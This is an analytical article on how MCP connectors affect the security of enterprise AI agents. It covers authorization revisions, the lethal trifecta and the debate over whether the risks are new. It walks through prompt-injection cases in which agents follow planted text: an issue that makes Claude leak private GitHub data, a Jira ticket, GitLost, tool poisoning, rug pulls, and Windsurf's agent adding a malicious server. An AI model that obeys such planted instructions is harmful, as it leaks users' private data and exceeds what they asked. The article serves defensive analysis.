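# Do MCP connectors change the security model of enterprise AI agents? Credentials, blast radius and read-only deployment

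## What a connector is and what it gives a model

A connector is software that lets an AI application read from or act on another system, such as a mailbox or a database. Today a connector is usually a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. MCP is an open standard by which AI applications find and use tools that run in other programs. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released it in November 2024. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) explains that the standard was needed because each new data source had required its own custom implementation, which made connected systems hard to scale.

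Companies have let programs access their records for decades, and their security staff require each program to have an account with limited permissions and a log of its activity. AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, now access the same records through connectors. Specialists disagree about whether this changes the security model of a company's systems or raises old access-control problems in a new place.

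Support staff at an imaginary software company use an assistant with connectors to three systems: an issue tracker, where customers and engineers report faults; the support mailbox, which anyone can email; and the customer database, which holds names, contracts and payment history. The assistant can read all three, and it can also comment on tickets, send mail and update customer records.

### Hosts, clients and servers

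MCP divides the work among a host, clients and servers. The host is the AI application, here the support assistant. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a part of the host that connects to exactly one server over MCP, so the support assistant needs three clients for its three servers.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a page of the current specification, gives most of the responsibility to the host. The host creates the clients, controls their connections, enforces security policy and consent, and assembles what the model reads. The designers left the complicated duties to the host so that servers would be easy to build. They also set an isolation rule that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

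The mailbox server therefore cannot read the customer database. This isolation applies only between the servers, because the host combines material from the mailbox and the database in the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next output.

### The path of one tool call

Suppose an employee asks an assistant which contract the customer in a ticket has. The assistant has read the ticket and now needs the customer's record. It gets this through a tool call, a structured request that the model chooses and a server carries out. Each step involves a credential (a key, password or token that proves the right to use a system), which stays outside the model throughout. The steps below follow the order in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) and the specification's pages on authorization.

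1. The client asks the database server for its tools. The server returns a list with a name, a description and a formal schema of the arguments for each tool. If the server is remote and uses authorization, the client already needs an access token at this point: the Model Context Protocol (2025) authorization rules oblige it to put the token in a header of every HTTP request. The server may shorten the list to the tools that the token's scopes allow, a scope being an entry in the list of things a token permits its holder to do.

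2. The host puts the tool list into the model's context, and the model picks a tool. Its output consists of the tool's name and the arguments, for instance a lookup tool and a customer number. The token stays in the client's storage.

3. The client wraps the model's choice in a message, adds the token in the header and sends the request. The server checks that the token is valid and that an authorization server issued it for this MCP server in particular.

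4. The MCP server queries the customer database with a second credential of its own. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) it must not pass on the token that it received from the client. The second credential may be a token from the database's own authorization service or a password in the server's configuration. A server that runs on the employee's own machine takes its credentials from its environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts.

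5. The database returns the record, the server sends it back as the tool's result, and the host adds it to the context. The model then answers the employee or picks another tool.

The model has used the authority of two credentials without receiving either one. The specification does not say this explicitly, but it follows from the form of the messages, in which the model supplies only a tool name and arguments. The model cannot repeat a password it never received, but hiding a credential does not limit its use. Anyone who can influence which tool the model calls, and with which arguments, gets the effect of the credential for that call. The customer who wrote the ticket has no password for the database, but the ticket's text is in the model's context and can influence what it looks up there.

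The model never sees a credential, with one exception. A server that has to remember something between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, can give the model a handle, an identifier to include in later calls. A server that authenticates callers should still check the caller's rights on every call, because the handle only identifies the stored data. Without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, which makes it a credential. For that case, Model Context Protocol guidance recommends a hard-to-guess random value and a limited lifetime.

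The maintainers describe tools as "model-controlled". They recommend that a person should always be able to refuse a call, and that the client show the user the arguments before sending them. A host that skips both recommendations still conforms to the standard. A server can also label its tools, for example as read-only. Clients must treat these labels, called tool annotations, as untrusted unless they trust the server.

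### How a conventional integration differs

The same company may have had a program that ran every night, read the new tickets, took the customer number from each, looked up the contract and sent an acknowledgement with fixed wording. That program also held credentials for three systems, quite possibly with wider rights than it needed. A developer had decided in advance which calls it made and in what order, so a reviewer could read the code and list every kind of action it would take. What a customer wrote in a ticket could change only the values in those calls, unless the developer had made one of the well-known errors that let data run as code.

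Nobody writes the assistant's sequence of calls in advance. The Agentic AI Foundation, which has looked after MCP since December 2025, gives a typical example in *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). A user asks ChatGPT for help preparing for a meeting, and the request may lead to calls to a calendar, Slack, a mailbox and Google Drive. The model works out which calls to make from the request and the results of earlier calls. A reviewer can list the tools available to the model, but there are too many possible sequences to list, and some depend on text that nobody at the company wrote.

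The protocol alone does not bring this about. A guide from AI Engineer points out that MCP works without any model, since ordinary application code can call a known tool in a fixed way. If the company rewrote its nightly program to use the assistant's three MCP servers, it would still have a conventional integration, only over a different protocol. The connector provides a standard route to a system, and the model chooses what to send along it. Anyone making an argument about the security of "MCP" has to make clear whether they mean the connector or the model's choices.

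Servers can also influence that choice, because their tool descriptions are text in the model's context. Since November 2026, servers can also deliver skills along with their tools, in a public beta announced in Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026). According to ITmedia's *MCPサーバがスキルも提供する「Skills over MCP」 ClaudeとClaude Codeで何ができる？* (2026), skills can hold best practices, step-by-step workflows and playbooks for a particular organization, and they update with the server, so the user installs nothing. A company that connects such a server takes in working instructions that the server's operator can later revise, much as with a software library that updates itself.

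### Six terms

A security model describes who may do what in a system, what its designers trust, where the boundaries are and which attackers they assume. For the nightly program, it might fit on a page and cover one service account, three systems, a fixed set of calls, and an attacker who tries to steal the account's password.

The attack surface is every point where an attacker can put something into a system or get something out. The assistant's attack surface includes every incoming email, every ticket a customer can edit and every tool description a server supplies. The blast radius is everything that someone could read, change or destroy if one agent or credential went wrong. If the database credential covers all customers, so does the blast radius, even though the employee asked about only one.

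Prompt injection is text planted in content a model reads, which the model then follows as if it were an instruction. In the example, it could arrive in an email actually written for the assistant rather than the support staff.

A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. The assistant would become one if such an email led it to send customer records to the email's author. The Model Context Protocol security pages use the term for a narrower case, in which an MCP server sits between clients and an outside service, and an attacker uses a stolen authorization code to get a token the user never consented to. The remedy for that attack is to ask the user to approve each newly registered client. This would not help against the email, because the email attack uses only valid tokens and genuine consent.

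Least privilege is the rule that each program gets only the access its task requires. An assistant that answers questions about contracts needs to read contracts, but it does not need to see payment histories or send mail.

### Authorization, revision by revision

The first revision of the protocol, dated 5 November 2024, had no authorization framework. The revision of 26 March 2025 added one based on OAuth 2.1, according to the changelog of the Model Context Protocol (2025), and also introduced tool annotations. OAuth is a family of standards that lets a person give an application access to an account without sharing the password. The application receives an access token with a limited scope instead.

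On 18 June 2025 the maintainers moved token issuance and user login from MCP servers to a separate authorization server (Parecki, 2025). They also required clients to name the server for which they want a token, so that a malicious server cannot get hold of tokens meant for others (Model Context Protocol, 2025). For example, if a malicious issue-tracker server takes the token that the assistant sent it and presents it to the customer-database server, the database server rejects it because the token names a different audience. This protection works only if the authorization server supports binding tokens to a named server.

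The revision of 25 November 2025 addressed connections between clients and servers with no prior relationship. For these, the Model Context Protocol (2025) changelog recommends client ID metadata documents. The client gives a web address as its identity, and the authorization server finds a document there with the client's name and the addresses to which the server may return the user after login. The revision also added incremental consent, which lets a client start with few scopes and request more when a server refuses a call for lack of them. This supports least privilege, but only if the server specifies which scopes a request needs. If it does not, the protocol's rules direct the client to request every scope on the server's published list, on the grounds that a general-purpose client cannot judge which ones it needs. The access requested then depends on which scopes the server's operator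 has listed.

The current revision of the Model Context Protocol dates from 28 July 2026. Its most visible change is a stateless core. The maintainers removed the opening handshake and the session, so every request now carries everything a server needs to process it. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release post stresses easier scaling, but the revision also matters for security because the tool's name now travels in an HTTP header. A gateway (a shared control point that checks and logs tool calls before they reach the servers) can therefore allow or refuse a call without reading the message body.

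The other main change in July concerns the issuer of a token. In a mix-up attack, someone who controls one authorization server gets a client to send it a code or token that a different, honest server issued. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers consider this more dangerous in MCP than elsewhere because one client typically deals with many servers, as the support assistant does. Clients must now compare the issuer's name in a response with the name they expected. However, the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog requires this check only when the response includes the name, and it only recommends that authorization servers send it. A later version is meant to require clients to reject responses without it. The July revision also deprecated dynamic client registration, the older way for unknown clients to register themselves.

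Authorization was still optional in the November 2025 specification, so an MCP server without it can conform to the standard. The authorization framework also assumes that a user is present at a browser to give consent. The Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers acknowledge this in their roadmap of 16 November 2026, writing that the caller is increasingly an agent acting for a user who is not present, and that existing servers rely on pasted API keys and long-lived tokens. *MCP leaderboard*, a live and undated count by the analytics software maker PostHog, shows OAuth accounting for 83.9% of agent sign-ins and personal API keys for 16.1%. PostHog's users are mostly developers, and the split could be quite different in a bank or a hospital. The maintainers plan to work on agent identity for coming releases and expect the next one on 30 March 2027.

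The changes to authorization between March 2025 and July 2026 concern who may call a server and with which token. They leave it to the host and the user to determine whether the user wanted a call that the model makes with a valid token.

### Adoption

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports that the MCP software development kits, the libraries developers use to build clients and servers, were downloaded more than 700 million times in the 30 days to 23 November 2026. A year earlier, the monthly figure was a little over 90 million. Total downloads have passed 5 billion, more than 4.5 billion of them in the past year. Automated build systems download the same library repeatedly, so these figures are better evidence of growth than of how many companies run a connector.

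Figures for actual use are patchier, but they show the same trend. The Agentic AI Foundation reported that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many tool calls in August 2026 as in January. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported over 950 servers in Claude's directory in July, with millions of people using them every day. By late November Anthropic cited more than 10,000 connectors for Claude, which may well include servers outside the directory. Honeycomb, which sells monitoring software, said in the Model Context Protocol release post that as of July agents already made nearly 20% of its interactive queries each month. At the hosting company Railway, deployments were among the most common calls, so some of this traffic changes live systems.

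### What a connector could change

Four parts of a security model could change when a company installs connectors like those of the support assistant.

The first is the list of principals, the people and programs that a system recognizes as actors. The customer database used to receive requests from employees and a few service accounts. Now it also receives them from a program that acts for an employee and chooses its own steps. Depending on the setup, the log may attribute these requests to the employee, the assistant or a shared key.

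A trust boundary is the point where a system stops trusting its input. The nightly program had one between its code and the ticket text. In the assistant, the ticket and the employee's request enter the same context, and it is an open question whether anything can keep them separate there.

Policy covers the rules on who may do what, and the place where a system enforces them. A company may allow support staff to look up any customer because each person does so a few dozen times a day and has a reason each time. An AI assistant with the same permission can make thousands of lookups an hour, and text in an email may trigger them.

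Finally, the assumed attackers used to be password thieves and dishonest employees. With connectors, they may also have to include anyone who can send a message to the support address and the operator of every server on the list.

Connectors change the security model if any of the four needs a kind of rule that existing access control cannot express. Otherwise, they raise a familiar problem in a new setting, and existing access control can handle it once someone has updated the lists and narrowed the permissions.

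## The view that connectors create a new security model

People who hold this view accept that connectors run on ordinary tokens and web requests, but they consider the caller new because it is a program whose next step depends on the text it has just read. The main official statement of the view is the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from May for organizations that want to use MCP in sensitive settings. Security companies, independent researchers and the MCP maintainers have made parts of the same case. The case rests on four claims: that models read instructions and data through one channel, that they choose their calls at run time, that servers can change after approval, and that the risk lies in the combination of tools.

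### Instructions and data in one channel

Older systems usually separate commands from data. Wallarm, an API security company, gives the examples of HTTP, which separates headers from bodies, and of databases, where a developer can fix a command in advance and let users supply only the values. If a customer then types a database command into a name field, the database stores it as a name. Language models lack this separation because they receive everything in the context as one run of text and have to infer from the wording which parts to act on.

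Some of that text comes from outsiders, including the server operators who write the tool descriptions. Researchers use the term "tool poisoning" for attacks made through these descriptions. In a demonstration that the NSA recounts, an assistant was connected to a legitimate server for WhatsApp and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool descriptions led the assistant to expose the user's WhatsApp messages from the legitimate server.

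Yang, Zheng and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Tencent write in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that attacks of this kind have no analogue in traditional software. This slightly overstates the difference, since misleading documentation can also lead a programmer to build something harmful. But a programmer reads documentation before the program runs, and colleagues can check the result. The researchers also describe the server behind a description as ordinary code with ordinary flaws.

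Models process instructions and data together, whatever protocol connects them to tools. *GitInject* (2026) tests agents that review code changes and sort issues in automated build pipelines on GitHub. These agents read strangers' text while holding elevated permissions, and a pipeline can pass them that text without an MCP server. Tool poisoning depends more on MCP. A company knows what is in the tool descriptions it writes itself, but MCP makes it normal for an outside operator to supply the descriptions.

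### Calls that nobody reviewed in advance

The model chooses its calls at run time, so approval before deployment determines only which actions are possible. Microsoft's June 2026 post *Information-flow control* offers the rule of thumb that whatever an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do through the model's own mistake or a prompt injection. A reviewer of the support assistant would therefore have to assume that it may send any customer's record to any address.

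The NSA adds that the same request can lead to different actions depending on what the model read earlier. A travel assistant may connect a question with an old email about a holiday or treat it as a new question, and an attacker can exploit this by preparing the context beforehand. The agency calls this a relatively new challenge that is often outside traditional information security practice.

None of this requires MCP, since a developer who gives a model ten hand-written functions also leaves the order of calls to the model. The one difference with MCP is that the list of tools can change while the agent is in use.

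### Servers that change after approval

An administrator who approves a server approves the tools and descriptions it offers that day. Under the Model Context Protocol, these may change later. A server that supports change notices should send one to subscribed clients, which can then fetch the new list, but the notice does not require the host to ask anyone for approval again. According to the NSA, operators can often change what a connected server does, or which data it reaches, without new consent, and users often do not find out.

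In a rug pull, a server works as expected until people trust it, and then it changes. The malicious server in the WhatsApp demonstration showed a harmless description at installation and replaced it after its second use. An honest operator can cause trouble in the same way by adding a feature that reaches data nobody considered when they approved the server.

Any hosted service can change without notice, but with MCP the change can be new text that steers the model as soon as the host loads it. A customer of a remote server also has no package to pin to a fixed version. This claim therefore depends on MCP more than the others do, or at least on fetching tools at run time from servers run by other people.

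A host could store the approved descriptions and block any tool whose description no longer matches. The *Enhanced Tool Definition Interface (ETDI)*, a design proposal, would add a security layer to MCP against both poisoning and rug pulls. Comparing descriptions would still not detect a server that changes its code without changing its descriptions.

### The lethal trifecta

The software developer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three things that together let an outsider steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The support assistant has all three because it can read the customer database and the open mailbox, and it can send mail. Willison says data can get out in many ways, including through an image that the application loads from the web or a link that the user clicks.

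In March 2026 the maintainers wrote on the Model Context Protocol blog that the risk profile depends on the whole session rather than on any single server. "Session" here means one conversation in the host, with all the tools connected to it, not the protocol-level session that the July revision removed. Whether a tool that searches email is safe, they write, depends on what other tools the agent has. Suppose the software company has approved the database server for its account managers and the mailbox server for its support staff, each after a proper review. An employee who connects both has a combination of tools that neither review covered.

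A review of an MCP server can also miss malicious text in the content the server retrieves. The security company Zenity found that a planted ticket in the issue tracker Jira could lead the coding assistant Cursor to leak a developer's token. Willison reports that Cursor's makers responded by advising users to review each MCP server before installing it and to use only those that access trusted content. A review of the Jira server would not have found the ticket, and an issue tracker collects text from other people, so its content can't be assumed to be trustworthy. The only way Willison knows to avoid such attacks is to remove one part of the trifecta.

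Tool annotations could help a host detect the combination. One existing annotation marks tools that interact with the outside world. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed others for trust and sensitivity, and the Model Context Protocol site still listed the proposal as a draft in May 2026. A host could use the proposed annotations to mark a conversation as tainted once it contains untrusted content, and then require approval for any action that sends data out. As with the existing annotations, the host could rely on them only if it trusted the server.

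The trifecta can also occur without MCP. As the maintainers point out, a single planted instruction can make an agent with unrestricted command-line access leak data, whether that access came through MCP or with the host.

### The GitHub demonstration

The best-known example is an attack that Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of the security company Invariant Labs described in *GitHub MCP Exploited* on 26 May 2025. GitHub hosts software projects in public or private repositories, and anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public one. The researchers used an account with several private repositories and a public one, which held a simple Pacman game. They connected Claude Desktop to the account through GitHub's official MCP server.

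1. The attacker filed an issue in the public repository, with instructions for an AI agent in its text.
2. The owner of the account asked the model, Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues there.
3. The model fetched the issues, followed the planted text and read the private repositories through the same server.
4. The model put what it had found into a pull request, a proposed change to the code, in the public repository, where anyone could read it.

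The leaked details included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Every conventional program in this attack worked as its makers intended. GitHub accepted an issue from a stranger, as it does for public projects, and the server carried out calls that the user's account permitted. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* confirms that the attack used no bug in the server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. Only the AI model did something its user did not want. Those who think connectors create a new security model expect AI models to do this and want systems that stay safe when it happens.

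In its account of the case, the NSA blames the blanket access that users grant to the GitHub server and refers to malicious or compromised tools. Invariant Labs, however, stressed that the attack works with fully trusted tools. A company that followed the NSA's wording might vet its tools more strictly, which would not have helped in this case.

The demonstration has limits. Claude Desktop asks by default for confirmation of each tool call, and the attack relies on users allowing all of them, which is a common habit. It was one staged attack on a demonstration account, so it shows that the route exists but not how often it works. Invariant Labs also has a commercial interest, since it sells software to detect such attacks. One server supplied all three parts of the trifecta, so the case illustrates the danger of combining tools but not of mixing suppliers.

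A token that covered only the Pacman repository would have prevented the leak. Invariant Labs recommends such limits but finds token permissions too rigid for many agents. It also proposes software that runs during the conversation and limits the agent to one repository per session. A token's scopes cannot express this limit, because the agent may access any of the repositories until it opens one. Ordinary permission lists are therefore not enough if agents need rules that depend on what they have already read.

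### What GitHub has changed since

GitHub's later changes to the server address different parts of the attack. In August, GitHub (2025) began scanning the inputs of tool calls in public repositories for exposed secrets, such as credentials, and blocking calls that contain them. A salary is not a credential, so the scan would probably have let the pull request through. In December, GitHub (2025) added a default filter that strips invisible characters and hidden formatting from issues and pull requests before the model reads them. The filter would not have removed the planted issue's text, which Willison reproduced in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, because the text consisted of ordinary visible sentences.

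An optional lockdown mode, also from December, would have worked. In public repositories, it withholds text written by anyone without push access (the right to change the code). But the GitHub documentation says a team can turn lockdown off for certain tasks, including sorting incoming issues, if the workflow has other safety controls. The support assistant would have the same problem, since it would be of little use if it could read only what staff had written.

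According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52644 · Github · Github Mcp Server* (2026), lockdown mode also had a bug in versions 0.22.0 to 1.1.1 that could make a server with several users check authors' rights with the first user's credentials instead of the current user's.

Since January, GitHub (2026) has also filtered the tool list by the token's permissions. This helps only if the agent has a narrow token.

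The most direct answer to the demonstration is information-flow control, which is still experimental. Software labels data, applies the same labels to anything derived from it, and checks them before each action. Microsoft and GitHub have extended the GitHub server so that it can label material from public repositories as public and untrusted, and material from private ones as private and trusted. GitHub's Copilot command-line agent can then block a public post if its context contains both untrusted text and private data. An agent that works only with public repositories, or only with private ones, runs without interruption.

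Users have to switch on both the labels and the check. As of June 2026 the check covered some of GitHub's tools and no other MCP servers. The labels also mark everything in a private repository as trustworthy, which is wrong if someone has pasted in an email from a customer.

In July 2026 Noma Security presented a similar attack, which it named GitLost, on GitHub's Agentic Workflows, which run an AI agent automatically in response to events in a repository. According to InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026), the targeted workflow started when someone assigned an issue. It read the issue's text, could read the organization's other repositories, including private ones, and posted a public comment.

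Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) treats the leak as a configuration error. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers say no code change can fix it. The two positions are compatible. Forkast reports that GitHub advises limiting each token to a single repository, limiting what public-facing workflows can write, and restricting whose content reaches the agent. Each measure removes one part of the trifecta, and an administrator can apply all of them through settings.

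### What the NSA considers new

The NSA regards authentication, authorization and input validation as still necessary, but writes that agentic systems, especially those with MCP, bring "novel and systemic risks" that established defences do not adequately address. It names three such risks: agents can call new tools while they are running, one agent may accept another's output without checking it, and material from different tasks can mix in long or overlapping contexts. All three could also arise in agents without MCP. The agency's specific complaint about MCP is how much the protocol leaves undefined.

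As the protocol stood in May, developers decided whether to tie a session to an identity. The NSA reports that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that the rest often fail to distinguish permission to read a record from permission to create, change or delete one. MCP also does not let the client and server exchange role permissions when they connect. Even if the support assistant presented a valid token, the database server would have no standard way to determine that the user is a support employee who may read contracts but not change them. Scopes can convey some of these permissions if the server uses them.

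Some of this changed in July, when the protocol dropped sessions, so there is no longer a session to tie to an identity. The NSA had also objected that MCP reverses the usual pattern, in which clients send requests and servers respond. The clearest example is sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model. The MCP maintainers deprecated sampling in July, though it will keep working for at least twelve months.

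Specialists disagree about the revision's net effect. Akamai, a network security company, says the revision ends session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but expects new abuse through interactive interfaces, long-running tasks and state that each application manages itself. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that planted text can expose the handles that now replace sessions. This is mainly a danger with servers that do not check the caller's rights on every call.

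The NSA concludes that the security of MCP depends heavily on "implementation discipline rather than protocol guarantees". The Model Context Protocol specification itself acknowledges that MCP cannot enforce its own security principles. One of these is that hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool. The "must" in that principle is in lower case, and the same page states that such words have formal force only in capitals.

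The agency also writes that builders can carry out most of its recommendations with standard tools such as proxies, firewalls and sandboxes. This seems to conflict with its statement that established strategies fall short, unless it means that security staff must put familiar tools in places where they did not need them before.

### What the protocol itself adds

MCP's own maintainers say it makes a dangerous combination easy to assemble, because users routinely bring tools from several servers into one conversation. Willison makes the same complaint. When each integration needed its own code, a company had to assign a developer to it, which gave security staff a chance to ask questions. If an employee can add a ready-made server, security staff may never get that chance.

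Many of those servers come from strangers. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides for MCP servers and found that 73% contained instructions to run code directly from a GitHub address with no integrity check. An attacker can publish a server whose name differs from a popular server's by one letter. There is a separate dispute over how hosts launch servers on a user's own machine.

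Maloyan and Namiot also asked whether the protocol's design makes attacks more likely to succeed. They analysed the December 2024 specification and identified three weaknesses. Servers declare their own capabilities and nobody verifies them, a server's sampling request can reach the model in the same form as a user's message, and one server's output can trigger calls to another with no record that the first server prompted them. They then ran 847 attack scenarios to compare MCP servers with the same tools called directly as functions. Attacks succeeded in 52.8% of cases with MCP and 26.4% without it.

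Planted text also works without MCP, as the lower figure shows. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret. It was largest, at 41.6 percentage points, for attacks that spread from one server to another. The researchers attributed this to the lack of isolation between servers, but a direct integration normally also puts the output of all its tools in one context, so another difference between the set-ups may have contributed. The models tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, are all several generations old, and MCP's maintainers have since deprecated sampling.

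The experiment is more informative about how much isolation limits what agents can do. With no barriers between servers, agents completed 94.2% of their tasks and 61.3% of cross-server attacks succeeded. Requiring users to approve each flow of data between servers reduced task completion to 87.4% and attack success to 31.7%. Banning such flows completely reduced task completion to 61.8% and attack success to 8.7%. People connect several systems to one assistant so that it can carry information between them, and a complete ban removes much of that benefit.

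Standardization also helps defenders. Microsoft puts its labels in a metadata field that MCP already provides, and it has published a gateway that can add them to the output of servers that weren't designed to provide them. If a company wrote a custom integration for each system, it would have to rebuild such a check for each one.

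## The view that connectors raise familiar access-control problems

Other specialists accept that these attacks work but see no need for a new security model. Checkmarx, which sells application security software, calls MCP's security challenges extensions of existing ones. A stronger version of this view is that computer scientists had described the support assistant's problem by 1988 and that their remedies still apply.

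### The compiler and the billing file

The term "confused deputy" comes from an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler there, a program that translates source code, which let customers name a file to receive its debugging output. The staff had given the compiler permission to write to its home directory so that it could store usage statistics, but the same directory held the company's billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for debugging output, the operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the bills.

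Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until someone gave the compiler the extra permission. The compiler then had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and its own permission, and it had no way to specify which to use for each file. Checking file names would not have helped for long, because the compiler would have needed an update for every new sensitive file.

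In the support assistant's case, the email's author plays the role of the Tymshare customer. This outsider supplies a customer number, the assistant passes it on with a valid token, and the database checks only the token. The problem can also arise the same way it did at Tymshare. An assistant that only summarizes mail can do little harm until someone connects it to the customer database, which requires no change to the assistant's code.

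Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes access to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of its name, and could not give it one for the billing file without already having one. An MCP tool call separates identification from authorization, because the model supplies the customer number and the client adds the token. If the host instead obtained a capability for one customer's record whenever an employee opened a case, a different customer number in an email would have no effect.

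The company TinyFish says that MCP's authorization rules already contain the core mechanisms of capability security, namely tokens issued for a named server and narrow scopes, although the rules don't cite that literature. This gives the rules too much credit, because a token for the database server with a scope for reading contracts still lets its holder read every customer's contract.

### Principles from 1975

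*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms. One is least privilege, which the paper applies to users as well as programs. Another is fail-safe defaults, under which the system refuses access unless a rule permits it.

The two computer scientists sorted security violations into unauthorized reading, unauthorized changes and denial of use to people entitled to it. A planted email could lead the assistant to cause any of these, and it is hard to think of a fourth kind. They also warned that the intruder may be an otherwise legitimate user, so even in 1975 a valid login was not enough to make a request safe.

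Saltzer and Schroeder's paper even covers rules that depend on what a program has already read, which Invariant Labs found missing from ordinary token permissions. They called these rules "strings on information", controls that stay attached to data after a program has received it. ADEPT, a system of the time, tracked the classification of everything that went into a file and gave the file the highest level it found. Microsoft's labels for the GitHub server use the same idea. But Saltzer and Schroeder described such systems as rare and their mechanisms as incomplete, and half a century later Microsoft's check is still experimental.

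### Existing interfaces, tokens and fixes

An MCP server may add little to the system behind it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) describes servers that put an MCP interface on an existing service, API or application. The existing system's checks still apply. If an account can't read payment histories in a customer database, an MCP server using that account can't read them either.

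The tokens have also become more conventional, as each revision has moved closer to standard OAuth. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that servers built in the first year probably rely on assumptions that the specification has since dropped. Companies already face this problem with other software that they have not updated.

Even the risks that Akamai expects from the July 2026 revision are mostly familiar to web developers. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) lists secrets exposed in HTTP headers, mismatches between headers and the message body that let a call bypass a check, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's code runs in a page the victim trusts.

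Flaws in MCP servers also support this view. Gorgiev and Sutton (2026) report in *Mapping NSA's MCP guidance to the OWASP MCP Top 10* that their employer, the security testing company Equixly, repeatedly found three well-known bugs in popular servers. Some servers ran commands hidden in their input, some fetched any web address they received, and some returned files from outside the permitted folder.

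The controls that the Coalition for Secure AI recommends would be ordinary for any networked system: minimum privileges, no write scopes where reading is enough, strict checks on arguments, sandboxes, signed packages and central logs. The coalition also advises builders to apply existing best practice for other protocols that let one program call another. Although the NSA warns of novel risks, it classifies MCP flaws under existing weakness categories.

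### The dispute over local server launch

In April 2026 a security company and Anthropic disagreed publicly about how hosts start local servers. A local server runs on the same machine as the host and exchanges messages with it over standard input and output (stdio), the text channels that the operating system gives every program. To start the server, the host passes a command from its configuration to a function in an MCP software development kit (SDK), which runs the command.

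The function in Anthropic's code that starts an MCP server runs any command it receives. If the command does not start a server, the function returns an error, but only after the command has run. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* called this a critical, systemic vulnerability. According to ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain*, the researchers first noticed it in GPT Researcher, a tool that let users enter the launch command for their own server. They traced the behaviour through a LangChain library to Anthropic's original code. Anyone who could enter that command could run any program on the machine that hosted the tool.

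OX Security executed commands on six live platforms and made more than 30 disclosures to the makers of affected software. It estimated that up to 200,000 instances were vulnerable, but this figure does not measure how many break-ins occurred.

Anthropic declined to change the design. ITPro quotes its statement that this was not a valid vulnerability because it "requires explicit user permission for the file change". Infosecurity Magazine's *Systemic Flaw in MCP Protocol Could Expose 150 Million Downloads* reports that, according to OX Security, Anthropic also described the launch mechanism as a secure default and left developers to check input.

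Anthropic's position assumes that whoever writes the launch command already has the right to run programs on that machine. This is true of a developer configuring a laptop, but not of a web service that lets strangers fill in the configuration, because the person giving permission there may be the attacker. OX Security does not really dispute where the immediate mistake lies, and in its technical post it calls passing user input to the launch function "bad practice".

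OX Security assumes that the maker of a widely used library has to plan for bad practice. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers wrote. They asked Anthropic either to restrict the function to commands that a developer had set in advance or to make developers switch on a clearly marked dangerous mode. This request follows the principle that Saltzer and Schroeder called fail-safe defaults.

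A list of permitted commands may not be enough, though. Flowise, a tool for building agents, had one, and OX Security bypassed it using an option of a permitted program. The company cites this as evidence that individual products cannot solve the problem with their own filters. The command list that OX Security wants in the SDKs would have the same weakness unless it restricted arguments as well as program names.

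In one case, the user had not given permission even on a personal machine. The coding editor Windsurf let its AI agent edit the file that lists MCP servers. Text from an attacker-controlled website led the agent to add a server to that file. Windsurf made the edit without showing the user what would change, then launched the server immediately. Windsurf is the only one of the ten products in OX Security's table with prompt injection listed as the attack route. Three of the ten had patches when OX Security published the table.

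The MCP project has since documented the boundary but not changed it. According to the project's *Security Policy*, a malicious local server can already run any code because someone started it. The stdio transport is not a sandbox, and anyone who runs servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the isolation. The project's *Security Best Practices* requires clients with one-click installation to show the exact command and obtain approval, and recommends a sandbox. The project's security group lists process isolation for stdio as a topic it shares with the transports group.

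These rules protect a person who installs a server on a laptop. A web service that accepts launch commands from its users still depends on its own developers for protection. MCPProxy (2026), a blog by a maker of MCP tools, concludes that somebody has to provide the secure defaults that the specification lacks. Kale sees the July revision as shifting enforcement further from the protocol to endpoints and developers.

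Researchers have started to ask who should enforce each defence. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by the part of the system that can stop them first. It finds that existing defences cluster around tools, with gaps in the host, the network transport and the supply chain.

The dispute supports the view that the problems are familiar. Programmers have long known that untrusted input should not reach a function that runs commands, and have long argued about whether the library or its user should prevent it. Only the Windsurf case in this argument depends on a language model.

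### Which threats are old, worse or new

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software flaws, has a beta Top 10 list for MCP. Its categories are exposed tokens, permissions that grow over time, tool poisoning, tampered software packages, command injection, prompt injection, weak authentication, missing logs, unapproved servers, and context shared between users or tasks.

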